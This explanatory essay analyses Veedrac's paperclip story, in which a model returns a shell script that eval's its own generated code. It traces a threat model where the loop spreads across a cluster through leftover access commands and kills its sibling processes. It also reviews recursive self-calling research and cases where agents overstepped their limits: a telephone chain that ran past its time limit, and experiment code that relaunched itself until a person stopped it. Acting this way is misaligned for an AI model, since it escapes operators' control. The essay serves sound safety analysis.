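Veedrac then stops the story and invites readers to say which of these points fails. Veedrac complains that people who worry about limited models rarely describe a specific failure, and that people who dismiss the worry rarely say how powerful a model would have to be to be dangerous.

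When the story resumes, the user needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model recommends two online shops. The user asks for a better way, and the model returns a short program for the shell, the part of an operating system that runs typed commands.

### The script, line by line

Here is the program with line numbers added and the wording of its prompts replaced by descriptions in square brackets:

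```
1  RUN_AI=./query-model
2  PREFIX='[the goal, and how to query the model again]'
3  $RUN_AI "${PREFIX}[request for a list of ideas]" |
4  while read -r SUGGESTION; do
5      eval "$($RUN_AI "${PREFIX}[request for code] ${SUGESTION}")"
6  done
```

Line 1 stores the name of a command that is supposed to send text to the model and print the completion. The model made up this name because it had no information about how it was being run. If no such command exists, the shell prints an error, the loop receives no ideas and the script ends without doing anything.

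Line 2 stores the text that will open every prompt. This text explains that the prompt belongs to a shell script for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow, and that code can query the model again. Under the shell language standard (The Open Group, 2024), every character inside single quotes keeps its literal value, so the prompt contains the names `$RUN_AI` and `${PREFIX}` rather than their values. Shell code that uses those names will work when line 5 runs it, because both variables exist there. A generated command can therefore pass on the paperclip goal word for word without restating it.

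Line 3 sends the model this opening text with a request for ideas on separate lines. The vertical bar at the end feeds the completion into the loop, where line 4 reads it one line at a time and stores each line as `SUGGESTION`.

Line 5 is the dangerous part. The shell first runs the command inside `$( )`, which sends the model a prompt asking for code that implements the idea, and replaces the command with its output. Then `eval` runs the returned code as commands, before any person sees it. `eval` is therefore the executor of an agent loop. Line 6 sends the shell back to line 4 for the next idea.

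Line 4 of the published script stores the idea as `SUGGESTION`, but line 5 misspells the name as `SUGESTION`. A second online copy of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* has the same error. According to *What are the advantages and disadvantages of using set -u* on Greg's Wiki, the shell normally replaces a name that has no value with an empty string, so every request for code would end in a colon followed by nothing. The script doesn't use the setting `set -u`, which would make the shell stop with an error before sending the faulty prompt.

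The script could still do harm despite the bug, because the opening text gives the goal. The model would probably return some program for getting paperclips, or guess what the missing suggestion was. The script would then make ten attempts at the same vague request instead of trying ten different ideas. Veedrac doesn't mention the bug, and the story goes on as if the script worked as intended.

### Eleven queries

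With the spelling corrected, the script makes one query for the list and one for each idea's code, so ten ideas take eleven queries. If the completion opens with "Here are some ideas:", the script will also request code to implement that line. The number of queries can also be lower. The Greg's Wiki page *I'm reading a file line by line and running ssh or ffmpeg* describes a common fault in which a command inside such a loop reads the remaining lines. If the code for the first idea did this, the script would skip the other nine and finish after two queries.

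Nothing has grown yet. The script makes its eleven queries, runs ten programs and ends. It keeps going only if some of those programs query the model again. Suppose that each script of this kind leads on average to r more scripts of the same kind. The expected number of queries over d levels is then

11 × (1 + r + r² + … + rᵈ⁻¹)

If all ten programs repeat the pattern, r is 10, and the total is 121 queries after two levels and about 1.2 million after six. If only one program in twenty repeats it, r is 0.5, and the total never passes 22 on average, no matter how many levels run. The number of queries per level grows, on average, only when more than one in ten generated programs starts another round.

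The script also runs one program at a time, waiting for each to finish before it requests the next. Veedrac describes the strategies as running in parallel, but that would require the generated code to start programs in the background. Assuming, for illustration, that each query takes five seconds, a sequential version could make about 17,000 queries in 24 hours. If the program for the first idea never finished, the other nine would never start.

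### How the imagined system grows

Veedrac doesn't assume that running the script would lead to disaster. The generated code might crash, or it might send thousands of emails and place a dozen orders, which would be a nuisance and might even produce paperclips. A third possibility takes up most of the story. Each of its steps needs something to be true:

1. One completion points out that the separate attempts aren't coordinated, and treats this as something to fix. The model must infer from a few lines of prompt that its output belongs to a larger agent that ought to be organised.
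2. That completion suggests tasks about the process itself, such as measuring the time left and passing the figure to later queries. A prompt about paperclips must therefore produce ideas about running the program.
3. The parent program is already running and can't be changed, so the code for such a task recreates it with the improvement built in. The opening text doesn't include the loop, so the model must reconstruct the loop or find the file.
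4. The new version asks its own subprograms for further improvements. Some of them inspect the computer and add what they find to later prompts, which requires that no sandbox prevents it.
5. Programs spread to other machines in the local cluster, using access commands left in the shell's history. Those commands must still work, and nobody must notice the extra load in time.
6. Most branches can fail as long as one survives. There must be many branches, and they must not all fail for the same reason.
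7. One branch starts saving its subprograms' outputs in a database. It must save useful things, and later prompts must include the right ones.
8. More queries, which summarise and criticise the work so far, reveal that this branch is better coordinated than the rest. It shuts the others down and keeps copies of their programs to check that it is still serving their purpose. The programs must have permission to stop one another.

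Eli Tyre, a commenter on the essay, asked how a branch could shut down its siblings when parents seemed to have access only to their own children's outputs. Veedrac answered that the tree only described which query led to which. All the programs run on one system with the same permissions, so any of them can list the running processes and stop them. Step 8 therefore requires only ordinary process control, and an administrator could prevent it by giving each program its own restricted account.

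Step 1 is harder to accept. DPiepgrass, another commenter, objected that the story ruled out any conception of self and then relied on the model to work out its role in a larger agent. Veedrac replied that the model doesn't have to believe anything about itself. If the prompt describes a tree of queries with a goal, a competent continuation will reflect what such a system would do. That is a fair account of how language models work, but Veedrac's sample prompt is much more detailed than the one in the script, with the history of the run, a list of available scripts and an estimate of costs. Some earlier program would have had to write that prompt, so the same difficulty would arise at an earlier query.

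The essay relies on a large number of branches to get past unlikely steps. If each branch had one chance in a thousand of completing the sequence, and the branches were independent, a thousand branches would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But the branches use the same weights and very similar prompts, and Veedrac says many are near copies of each other, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

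Even a well-organised system of this kind depends on a model that is "no smarter than it was before". In the story, good organisation turns many ten-second thoughts into something far more capable. A later commenter, nick lacombe, noted that the model must be smart enough to combine its recursive outputs into something that converges on a goal, and Veedrac agreed. Researchers have since built systems that call themselves recursively, and those systems' results are better evidence on this point than the story.

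### What the tiger is

By optimality Veedrac means how closely something approaches a best answer. A nuclear weapon has a lot of it within its domain, and so does a best-fit line on a chart, though neither tries to do anything. The essay never sets its argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Training a model to give good answers to a very wide range of questions makes it skilled at finding effective answers, sometimes better ones than any it saw in training.
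2. For many goals, the most effective answers use powerful means, and powerful means can badly damage things that the goal doesn't mention.
3. A program that acts as an agent is one of the most powerful of these means and one of the easiest to reach, because a few lines of code will start one.
4. A model can return such a program because it would work. The model needn't want anyone to run it or have any aims of its own.
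5. Removing wants and plans from a model therefore leaves the main source of danger in place. The danger comes from skill at finding effective answers, and agency puts that skill to use.

In the comments, Veedrac restated the conclusion as the claim that being an agent is mainly a way of using power, not a source of it. A dog is an agent because it has goals and tries to achieve them, but it is not much of a threat to the world. The agent in the paperclip story is a set of "janky generated scripts", and all of its cleverness comes from the model.

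Veedrac defends the conclusion by imagining a user who tries to ban agents. The user forbids the model to call itself, and the model's answer is to get another model to write the code. The user then accepts only advice about building a paperclip factory, and that advice leads to the invention of self-replicating nanotechnology, which someone could turn into a weapon by sending it the wrong string of bits. Finally, the user asks only for help with existing technology, and the model's advice improves computers so much that somebody else builds a dangerous AI.

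The nanotechnology case supports premise 2 without involving agents, if a model could invent such a thing. The computer case is weaker, because it would apply equally to a brilliant human chip designer. When strangers cause the harm by using general progress for their own purposes, the argument is about powerful technology as a whole, and keeping the model a tool was never supposed to prevent such harm.

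David Udell instead read the story as one about a weak optimiser accidentally finding a stronger one that need not share its goals, and thought the builder was already at fault for relying on the model's deficiencies. Veedrac accepted that the model was not safe and called it a "test dummy" for making people state exactly what would go wrong. Veedrac argued that developers will probably have no formal guarantees about what their models value but will have a lot of control over how the models compute, so it is worth knowing how much protection that control gives.

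### Whether the listed limits hold

The commenter janus accepted the invitation to find the failing points before reading on to the script. Janus argued that although the model may have no wants, it predicts the words of characters who do, and predicting text about people who plan includes predicting their plans. The model's thinking can also extend beyond one pass through the network, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A few pages of context are enough to state an intention, work through it and revise it, and the model can repeat an important detail before it drops out of the context window. The model could even gain some self-knowledge during a long completion. For example, if the text falls into a repetitive loop, the model could recognise the loop as typical of language models and continue accordingly.

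Veedrac replied that a model able to work around a limit would still need something to lead it to do so. Almost none of its training text would have encouraged it to repeat old material just to keep it in view, and training would have penalised the habit heavily. Veedrac conceded that this argument wasn't strong enough and might stop holding at "some inconvenient future point". It no longer holds for the main commercial models, which developers now train on long tasks where writing out intermediate steps and keeping notes earn a higher score.

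This helps the essay more than it harms it, because Veedrac's argument never depended on the assembled system having those limits. The sentence at the top of each prompt replaces a want, the database replaces memory, and commands that inspect the computer provide later queries with information about where they are running. If the model can already plan within one completion, the story needs fewer lucky steps. But the claim that the agent came from a model with nothing agent-like about it is weaker, because that description now fits few of the models people use.

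### Planning while acting

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, disputed the separation between skill and agency. A commenter had summarised the essay as saying that agency is "orthogonal" to optimisation power, meaning that a system could have any amount of one with any amount of the other. Ngo called this clearly false on any reasonable definitions. He argued that agents have to think while they carry out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine one part of a system working out every step and another adding agency at the end. He granted that an oracle and an agent differ by one line of code in the limit of perfect prediction, but thought that reasoning from that limit would confuse people about realistic systems.

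Veedrac answered that the script requests each action when it needs one instead of working from a finished plan, and that a model that can suggest a good next action given everything observed so far is still different from an agent that carries the action out.

The ReAct experiments give some support to both. Yao and colleagues' largest model could act through a harness without retraining, but their smaller ones did badly until they had trained on successful transcripts. Choosing the next step after a surprise is partly a separate skill, and a model can be good at answering questions without having much of it. Veedrac's distinction between suggesting and executing still holds, but "orthogonal" is too strong a word.

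Ngo also complained that the essay "reads more like a story than an argument", starting with an intuition and building elaborate explanations around it. Veedrac took this as a failure to communicate. Ngo admitted not reading the essay very carefully but maintained that the concern still applied. The complaint has some merit, because a story can show that a sequence of events is conceivable but gives little evidence of how likely each step is. Veedrac had criticised others for never saying how capable a model must be before it is dangerous, but the essay doesn't specify this either.

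Ngo made a similar objection more precisely in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, another safety researcher. Wentworth's position there resembles premises 2 and 3. He argues that most plans that would cure cancer involve acquiring resources and pursuing goals in ways that ignore human values, so the danger is in the search for a plan, whoever carries the plan out. Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster and proving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument can be worded the same way for all of them, yet chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing any resources. So the argument needs some further fact about a task to show that the task is dangerous.

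Ngo thought the argument clearly failed for chess and guessed that it also failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. That leaves open whether it holds for curing cancer. Another commenter proposed that the risk depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo found this sensible but saw no reason to set the threshold at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

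### Harmless answers

Eli Tyre admired the essay but thought it was wrong about outputs. Tyre argued that most extremely optimised outputs are benign, and that the danger comes from the process of optimising. For example, someone might want to know the length of a piece of wood to the nearest atom. The equipment needed to measure it could be dangerous, but the answer would be a number on paper.

Veedrac agreed that the number is safe, but for a different reason: a length leaves very little room for a clever answer. The Newton–Raphson method, a standard procedure for solving equations, can optimise without limit and hurt no one, because it only returns a number. The shortest program that would get the piece of wood measured could be dangerous, since programs can do almost anything. Veedrac added that a baseball optimised far enough for speed would end the world, while a dumpling optimised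 to weigh exactly one kilogram would not.

Tyre then worked out why pushing hard on one quantity tends to disturb others. Human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow ranges, including the oxygen level in the air and the virulence of viruses. Even a target that seems moderate, such as holding oxygen at exactly 21.45600 percent, would require changing the planet in a way that would not otherwise happen. Tyre concluded that if the world still looks normal afterwards, nobody has optimised very hard.

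Veedrac's reply gives the more useful test, which is how much an answer can contain. A program that must name one of ten trains has ten possible outputs, and none of them is an agent. The commenter on Armstrong's post felt safe with Google Maps for the same reason. A model that returns a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, and some of them are working agents. Restricting a language model to a short list of answers would make it much less useful, since people pay for language models precisely because they can write programs.

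### Leaving the script alone

In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the user reads the script, sees that it would carry out unspecified strategies without limits, and buys the paperclips online instead of running it. Veedrac admits that one could take this as evidence that systems without agency are much safer. The model just printed the script, whereas a clever agent that wanted it to run would have tried to persuade the user or disguise the code.

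The essay understates this point. If the model isn't trying to get its answer carried out, an ordinary refusal works every time, but somebody has to refuse. Kronopath responded to the ending by linking to a hobbyist project that let people control the terminal in plain English through GPT-3, and added that if such code exists, "someone is going to run that code", perhaps with a tool that does it at the press of a button.

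Veedrac was not persuaded, arguing that GPT-3's code posed no existential risk and that members of the public couldn't have prevented one by declining to use it. Veedrac thought it would be a shame if readers took away only "don't run code from neural networks", because text can influence the world in many other ways and code is just unusually quick and precise. Another commenter, scottviteri, wondered whether developers would train their models not to write code that calls the model. The essay's ban on self-calls suggests how this training might fail, since the model could recommend a different model instead.

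Kronopath's half-joking remark has proved a very accurate forecast. Commercial harnesses now routinely run shell commands written by models. In *LLMs struggle with the shell, too*, a programmer complains that these harnesses tend to improvise commands rather than save scripts that a person could read and run. The programmer wants to see the scripts because one written to compare image files reported a match when the images differed. The user in Veedrac's story could prevent what follows by reading six lines before running them, but most of Anthropic's testers let a plainly dangerous command through.

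## Models that call themselves

Veedrac expected many well-organised calls to a model to be far more capable together than any single call. Researchers have since tried this approach for answering questions about texts too long for a context window. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave a model a programming session in which the code it writes can call a model again.

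Harnesses usually handle a long text by compaction, which means summarising older material, as Codex does. This works when most of the text doesn't matter, but fails when the answer depends on nearly every line, because any summary leaves something out.

### A prompt stored as a variable

A recursive language model, or RLM, is a harness that keeps the user's prompt out of the model's context window. In tidied notation, the algorithm runs:

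```
state = start_python(prompt = P)
state = add_function(state, sub_call)
history = [short description of state]
repeat:
    code = model(history)
    state, printed = run(state, code)
    history = history + code + short description of printed
    if state contains Final: return Final
```

The harness starts a Python session and stores the whole prompt, however long, as an ordinary variable. It then adds a function that sends a new prompt to a model and returns the completion. The model receives only the stored prompt's length, its opening words and instructions for accessing the rest. It replies with code, which the harness runs. Variables last from one round to the next, but the model sees only the beginning and the length of whatever its code prints, so it can't fill its context by printing the whole text. When the code sets a variable called `Final`, the harness returns that value and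 stops.

Suppose a railway has 20,000 messages from passengers and wants to know how many describe a missed connection. A keyword search would overlook "we watched the Lyon train leave without us". The model could write this instead:

```
count = 0
for batch in batches_of_100(prompt):
    count += int(sub_call("How many of these describe a missed connection? " + batch))
Final = count
```

That makes 200 sub-calls, and none of the messages enters the context of the model that wrote the loop.

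Zhang and colleagues compare this with a harness that looks similar but can do much less. That harness also offers code and sub-calls, but it puts the user's prompt into the context window, so the window limits the input. The model has to write out its final answer token by token, which limits the output too. Code can't trigger sub-calls, which are a separate action, so the model would have to write 200 requests to get through the railway's messages. When code can make the sub-calls, a four-line program can do the same job.

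Even when the printed output is trimmed, the loop can run only a limited number of rounds. If the window holds K tokens and each round adds c, the limit is about K/c rounds. A window of 272,000 tokens allows 136 rounds of 2,000 tokens each, though each round can start any number of sub-calls.

An RLM takes in text and returns text, as a bare model does, but internally it runs an agent loop. A user can't tell from the exchange alone which kind of system produced the answer.

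### What each level added

The researchers tested recursion depths from 0 to 3. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't make sub-calls. At depth 1, its code can call a plain model. At depth 2, its code can start another RLM, which has its own Python session and can call a plain model. Depth 3 adds one more level of RLMs. The programmer sets the maximum depth, and if code at that depth requests another RLM, the harness calls a plain model instead. To save money, the GPT-5 version sent its sub-calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so it was not strictly calling itself.

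The tests differ in how much of the text matters to the answer. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over a few of 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. In OOLONG, the model must sort nearly every entry in a long list by meaning and then compare or count the types. OOLONG-Pairs has 20 queries about pairs of entries and is scored out of 100, with both missing and wrong pairs lowering the score.

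| Model and test | Direct | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
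| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

The most striking result is GPT-5's rise from 0.1 to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, more than half of which came before self-calls were added. The difficulty was the number of pairs, not the length of the lists, which at 32,000 tokens would fit into GPT-5's window eight times over. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, but Python can go through them all once each entry has a label. Self-calls then improved the labels, because deciding what a question is about takes more than a keyword search. The exact size of each further gain is uncertain because there were only 20 queries.

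Self-calls helped little on tasks that mostly involve finding information. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when it ran GPT-5 and had the documents in a file, slightly better than the RLM at any recursion depth. On OOLONG-Pairs, it scored 4.8. So recursion helps most when the answer needs a separate judgement about each of many passages.

Calling itself can also help a model with long chains of reasoning, though unevenly. On a set of problems with many dependent steps, the newer GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% directly and 50.6% as an RLM. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. After the researchers added hints about how to break the problems down, the RLM solved 65.6% overall and beat the direct version in every subject. Deciding how to divide a problem is evidently a separate skill, and the researchers' hints supplied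 part of it.

These results partly support Veedrac, because the same weights did far better with a different program around them. But the gain depended on the model being able to write that program, so Veedrac's "janky generated scripts" would have had to work fairly well.

### When recursion hurts

Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, got its lowest CodeQA score at the greatest depth, 44.0 compared with 66.0 when it couldn't make sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, which were much more common in Qwen3-Coder's code than in GPT-5's. At greater depths the sub-calls also write code, so they make the same mistakes and return failures to the code that called them. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, the same model gained over 20 points from the second level.

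With the prompt written for GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder also tried to make a sub-call for everything, and it made thousands of them on basic tasks. The researchers had to add a warning that calls are expensive and an instruction to batch material.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) reran two of the tests, OOLONG and one that asks for a number planted in a long irrelevant text, with other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Both models found the planted number every time when they read the text directly. As an RLM, DeepSeek found it 85% of the time at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while Kimi found it 90% of the time at both depths. On OOLONG, Kimi's score fell from 86.6 when it read the text directly to 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek's rose from 0 to 42.1 at depth 1, then dropped to 33.7 at depth 2.

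The time taken grew much faster than the errors. DeepSeek needed 3.6 seconds on average to find the planted number directly, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In Wang's transcripts, the model made redundant sub-calls to check answers it already had. One OOLONG question took over twelve minutes. In another case, DeepSeek replied with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126) instead of the invented "magic numbers" in the text.

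Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. DeepSeek's zero on OOLONG is also misleading, because it had found answers but wrapped them in long explanations instead of using the required format. The jump to 42.1 therefore overstates what recursion added. These OOLONG texts were also at most 65,536 tokens long, and Kimi clearly handled them whole without trouble. The slowdown is harder to dismiss and, together with the GPT-5 results, suggests that extra levels of recursion help only if a model writes reliable code and stops when it has the answer.

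### Counting the calls

Suppose that each call makes b further calls, down to depth d, where the calls make none. The total is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1)

for any b above 1. (Multiply the left side by b, subtract the original sum, and everything cancels except bᵈ⁺¹ − 1.) With b = 5 and d = 3, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 calls. With b = 10, it is 1,111. The loop over the railway's messages made 200 sub-calls, and if each of those made 200 more, the total would be 40,201.

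Zhang and colleagues ran their calls one after another. At five seconds each, 156 calls would take 13 minutes that way. If all the calls on a level ran at the same time, the four levels would take 20 seconds, plus the time needed to combine the answers at the upper levels.

The formula counts an RLM as a single call, but an RLM calls its model once per round. In the example with 156 calls, 31 are above the bottom level. If each of those runs for ten rounds, the model runs 310 times for them and once for each of the 125 calls at the bottom level, for a total of 435.

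The number of tokens can grow much more slowly than the number of calls. If the 125 calls at the bottom divide a million-token text equally, each reads 8,000 tokens, and together they read the text once, as a single call with a big enough window would. This may partly explain why GPT-5's average cost on OOLONG-Pairs rose only from $0.33 at depth 1 to $0.39 at depth 3. The saving disappears when sub-calls receive overlapping pieces or repeat each other's work, as they did for Wang. In the original tests, too, a few runs in which GPT-5 struggled to find an answer raised the average cost above that of a direct call, though the typical run cost less. Zhang and colleagues list "exploding sub-call costs" among the problems they leave to others.

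Errors build up over many calls just as they do over the steps of a loop. If each call independently has a 2% chance of spoiling the result, a run of six calls succeeds about 89% of the time, and a run of 156 calls about 4%.

### Why a short context can help

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied the theory of recursion in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* and reduced it to two operations. A "call" pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only the sub-question. A "return" deletes the intermediate reasoning in the new context and passes its answer back to the paused one. Paused contexts can be kept in ordinary storage, so only the active one has to fit in the model's context window.

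This saves room when searching a game, for example. To find out whether a player can force a win, a program has to try each move, then each reply, and so on. Writing out the whole search soon fills any context window. With calls and returns, each context holds one position, and the model calls itself on each position that can follow, getting back only "win" or "lose".

Let S be the length of the longest context, which must be at least as long as the input. Yang and colleagues proved that the amount of computation a model can do depends on the depth:

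- With no recursion, it can solve any problem that takes about S steps, and nothing that takes much more than S² steps.
- With a fixed number of levels, it can solve any problem that needs about S units of memory. A model that keeps summarising its own work in a single context can do the same.
- With unlimited depth, it can solve any problem that takes up to 2ᴼ⁽ˢ⁾ steps, meaning a number of steps that grows exponentially with S.

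More elaborate harnesses add nothing to these limits, as long as each level has the same amount of room.

The exponential gain may require exponential depth, and the model may repeat the same sub-calls a huge number of times unless something stores the answers. RLMs with one to three levels belong in the middle case. For them, calling and returning has no advantage in principle over keeping a good running summary, although their Python variables provide memory that the stripped-down model lacks. Recursion also can't make a context shorter than the text a call has to read. An RLM works around this limit by using code to select the relevant slice.

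So the practical benefit of shallow recursion must come from somewhere else, perhaps from models making fewer mistakes when they have less text in their context. Yang and colleagues trained identical small networks to reproduce searches of Go positions on a four-by-four board. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive network reproduced 38.5% correctly, while a network that wrote everything in one context reproduced 1.0%.

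In September 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues offered an explanation in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained two networks on nested arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained one network on the full written record of each calculation. They trained the other on the same steps but gave it each sub-problem separately, so when it had to square 4, its input contained nothing else.

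Both networks were nearly perfect on new expressions of the kind they had trained on. The researchers also proved that seeing the full record does little harm in that situation, because a network can learn to ignore the irrelevant parts. But when the record was 1.5 to 2 times longer than the training limit, the network with separate contexts still got 99.6% right, while the network that saw the full record got 14.2%.

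The full record contains accidental clues. Suppose that in every training example, a number deep inside the calculation happens to equal the final answer. Copying that number is a simpler rule than doing the arithmetic, and it fits the training data perfectly. A network that can't see the number can't learn to copy it. The researchers planted six clues of this sort, then changed the examples so that the clues no longer matched the answers. The network with the full record still followed the clue in about 70% to 99% of cases, while the network that couldn't see the clues got at least 86% of the answers right.

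These were six-layer networks trained from scratch on artificial sums, so the result is good evidence about training with separate contexts but much weaker evidence about prompting GPT-5 to use them. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a large model would judge a hundred passengers' messages better without the other 19,900 in its context.

A sub-call with a separate context can also lack information it needs. When Yang and colleagues trained a model to solve logic puzzles recursively, they put the original puzzle at the top of every context. DeepSeek's answer about nuclear physics is what we would expect if a sub-call had received the question without the text.

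### Running the completion as the program

An RLM's code can start as many sub-calls as it likes, but the harness still decides when the main model runs again and adds to its history by a fixed rule. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, removed that rule as well. The definition fits on one line:

self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))

Here `complete` prompts the model to continue a piece of program text, and `eval` runs the result. If the finished program contains another self-call, the argument of that call becomes the next prompt. Otherwise, the run ends. (Veedrac's paperclip script has the same form.) The harness still runs the code and provides the tools, but it no longer contains a loop.

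| Design | What decides on sub-calls | What starts the next main turn | What sets the next prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loop, such as ReAct | the harness, if it allows any | the harness | the harness |
| RLM | the model's code | the harness | the harness, by a fixed rule |
| Self-programmed execution | the model's code | the model's code | the model's code |

In the fixed loop that booked the train to Lyon, the harness always added the railway's refusal to the history and called the model again. Under self-programmed execution, the completion containing the order for the 7:04 must also contain instructions for what happens next. Those instructions might keep the refusal and drop the list of fares, try the 9:30 without calling the model again, or pass the details of three trains to three new model calls for comparison.

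O'Connor's theorem about this design treats the whole system as a machine that moves from state to state. Each state supplies a prompt, the model returns a completion, and the harness's rules turn the completion into the next state. In a fixed loop, the model has a limited choice of next states, because the next state is always the old history plus one more action and its result. In a harness that simply runs the completion, the model can make any possible state the next one by writing the right completion.

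The proof starts from the fact that each state is a program that has paused to call the model. The model can write out that program as its completion, and when the harness runs it, the program pauses at the same call. A model could therefore also write any computable harness, including ReAct's loop, and continue inside it. The model's text determines what happens next, and no programmer has ruled out any of the possibilities beforehand.

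The theorem shows which completions exist, but a model may never write the useful ones. The theorem also covers only the program's state. No completion can call a tool that the harness doesn't provide.

This required a new programming language, SPELL, a dialect of Lisp. The program text is also the model's context, so the program for the second turn begins with the code from the first. Running all of it would order the train ticket again on every turn. SPELL therefore lets only the last expression in a program have outside effects and keeps the earlier ones as inert text. Each self-call also starts with fresh variables, so an inner program can't overwrite those of the program that called it.

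### How well models ran themselves

No model had trained on SPELL, so each had to learn the language from its prompt. O'Connor compared GPT-5.4 in SPELL and in OpenAI's Codex, mostly on two sets of programming tasks. At medium effort, SPELL solved 36 of 80 tasks on Terminal-Bench and Codex solved 39. On SWE-bench Lite, which uses real bug reports, SPELL solved 171 of 300 and Codex solved 172. SPELL cost $25.72 on Terminal-Bench and Codex cost $46.96, largely because the model's programs in SPELL discarded old tool results instead of sending them again each turn.

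A simple open-source harness with a fixed loop did better than either on Terminal-Bench, with 44 tasks. On AppWorld, where the model operates simulated apps, SPELL solved 42.1% of the tasks for $32.99, while Codex solved 63.2% for $10.98. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5.4 with Codex or something like it, which puts SPELL at a disadvantage in these comparisons. The results show that an agent can work without a fixed loop, but they give little reason to think that it works better, at least before anyone trains a model for it.

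O'Connor tested whether GPT-5.4 could organise calls to copies of itself in three games, with eight trials of each. In an auction, it had to collect sealed bids from three separate calls and name the winner, and it succeeded in all 8 trials. In a game of telephone, it had to write a loop that passed a sentence through eight calls, each of which reworded it, and it succeeded in 4 of 8. In a version of twenty questions shortened to eight turns, it had to choose an animal and answer questions from fresh calls without including the animal in their prompts, and it succeeded in 7 of 8.

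The games were harder when the copies ran at the same time and exchanged messages. GPT-5.4 completed only 9 of 24 trials of this version. It sent malformed messages, addressed copies that didn't exist and sometimes ran out of time. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which still had no training in the language, completed 22 of 24, though at least one participant made a mistake in 13 of those.

GPT-5.4 hardly ever delegated on its own. In 1,125 transcripts from the two sets of programming tasks, it used one self-call per turn to continue its own work, much as an ordinary loop would, and never called a fresh copy of itself to take over part of a task. It consulted a plain text model nine times. Six of those calls came from a single run in which it asked for help with the adventure game Zork but still failed to finish the game. O'Connor then added instructions about delegation and reran 32 tasks. GPT-5.4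 called no fresh copies of itself in the 29 transcripts that ran to completion.

Qwen3-Coder, by contrast, made thousands of sub-calls, but its prompt "strongly encouraged" it to use them. In Veedrac's story, the system grows only if each script leads on average to more than one further script of the same kind. For GPT-5.4 on ordinary programming work, that average was zero. Training could raise that average. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on about a thousand transcripts of a larger one working as an RLM, and the small model's scores as an RLM rose by a median of 28%. O'Connor hopes someone will train a model for SPELL in a similar way.

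### Same goal, same permissions

Recursion lets a model work through texts longer than its context window and divide a job into pieces it can handle. O'Connor's design also lets the model choose its own control flow. None of these abilities gives the model a goal. In the railway example, the user wanted a count of missed connections, and each sub-call answered a question about a hundred messages. The purpose was in the user's request and the line of code that added up the answers. A sub-call needs no information about what the total is for.

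Self-programmed execution makes it easier for the system to lose its goal. A fixed loop such as the one that booked the train sends the traveller's request again on every turn. In self-programmed execution, the model's program determines what the next prompt keeps, shortens or leaves out, so it could drop the request by mistake. O'Connor acknowledges that the user has less direct control over the context that later actions are based on.

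Self-calls don't create new permissions either. O'Connor's harness provides tools in named groups, so a user can let an agent read files without letting it write or run them. A thousand copies of a read-only agent still can't write a file. But copies can use an existing permission many times. If a harness lets each call spend up to €50 and nobody limits the whole run, 156 calls can spend €7,800. The limits therefore need to cover the total number of calls, the total cost and the depth of the self-calls.

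One of GPT-5.6 Sol's games of telephone shows why it helps to have more than one limit. The message was supposed to pass through three copies and return, but the chain kept going. The 15-minute time limit wasn't working, and the game ran for 37 minutes before it hit the harness's limit of 80 nested levels. The nesting limit worked because every call went through the harness, but a program that relaunches itself through the operating system bypasses the harness.

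## Programs that restart or rewrite themselves

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier relaunch of that kind. The paper describes a harness for automated research that prompts a language model for ideas, has a coding assistant edit a small machine-learning program to test them, runs the experiments and writes a paper. In one run, the generated experiment code used the operating system to start the same script again, and Python processes kept multiplying until a person intervened.

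### A script that started itself

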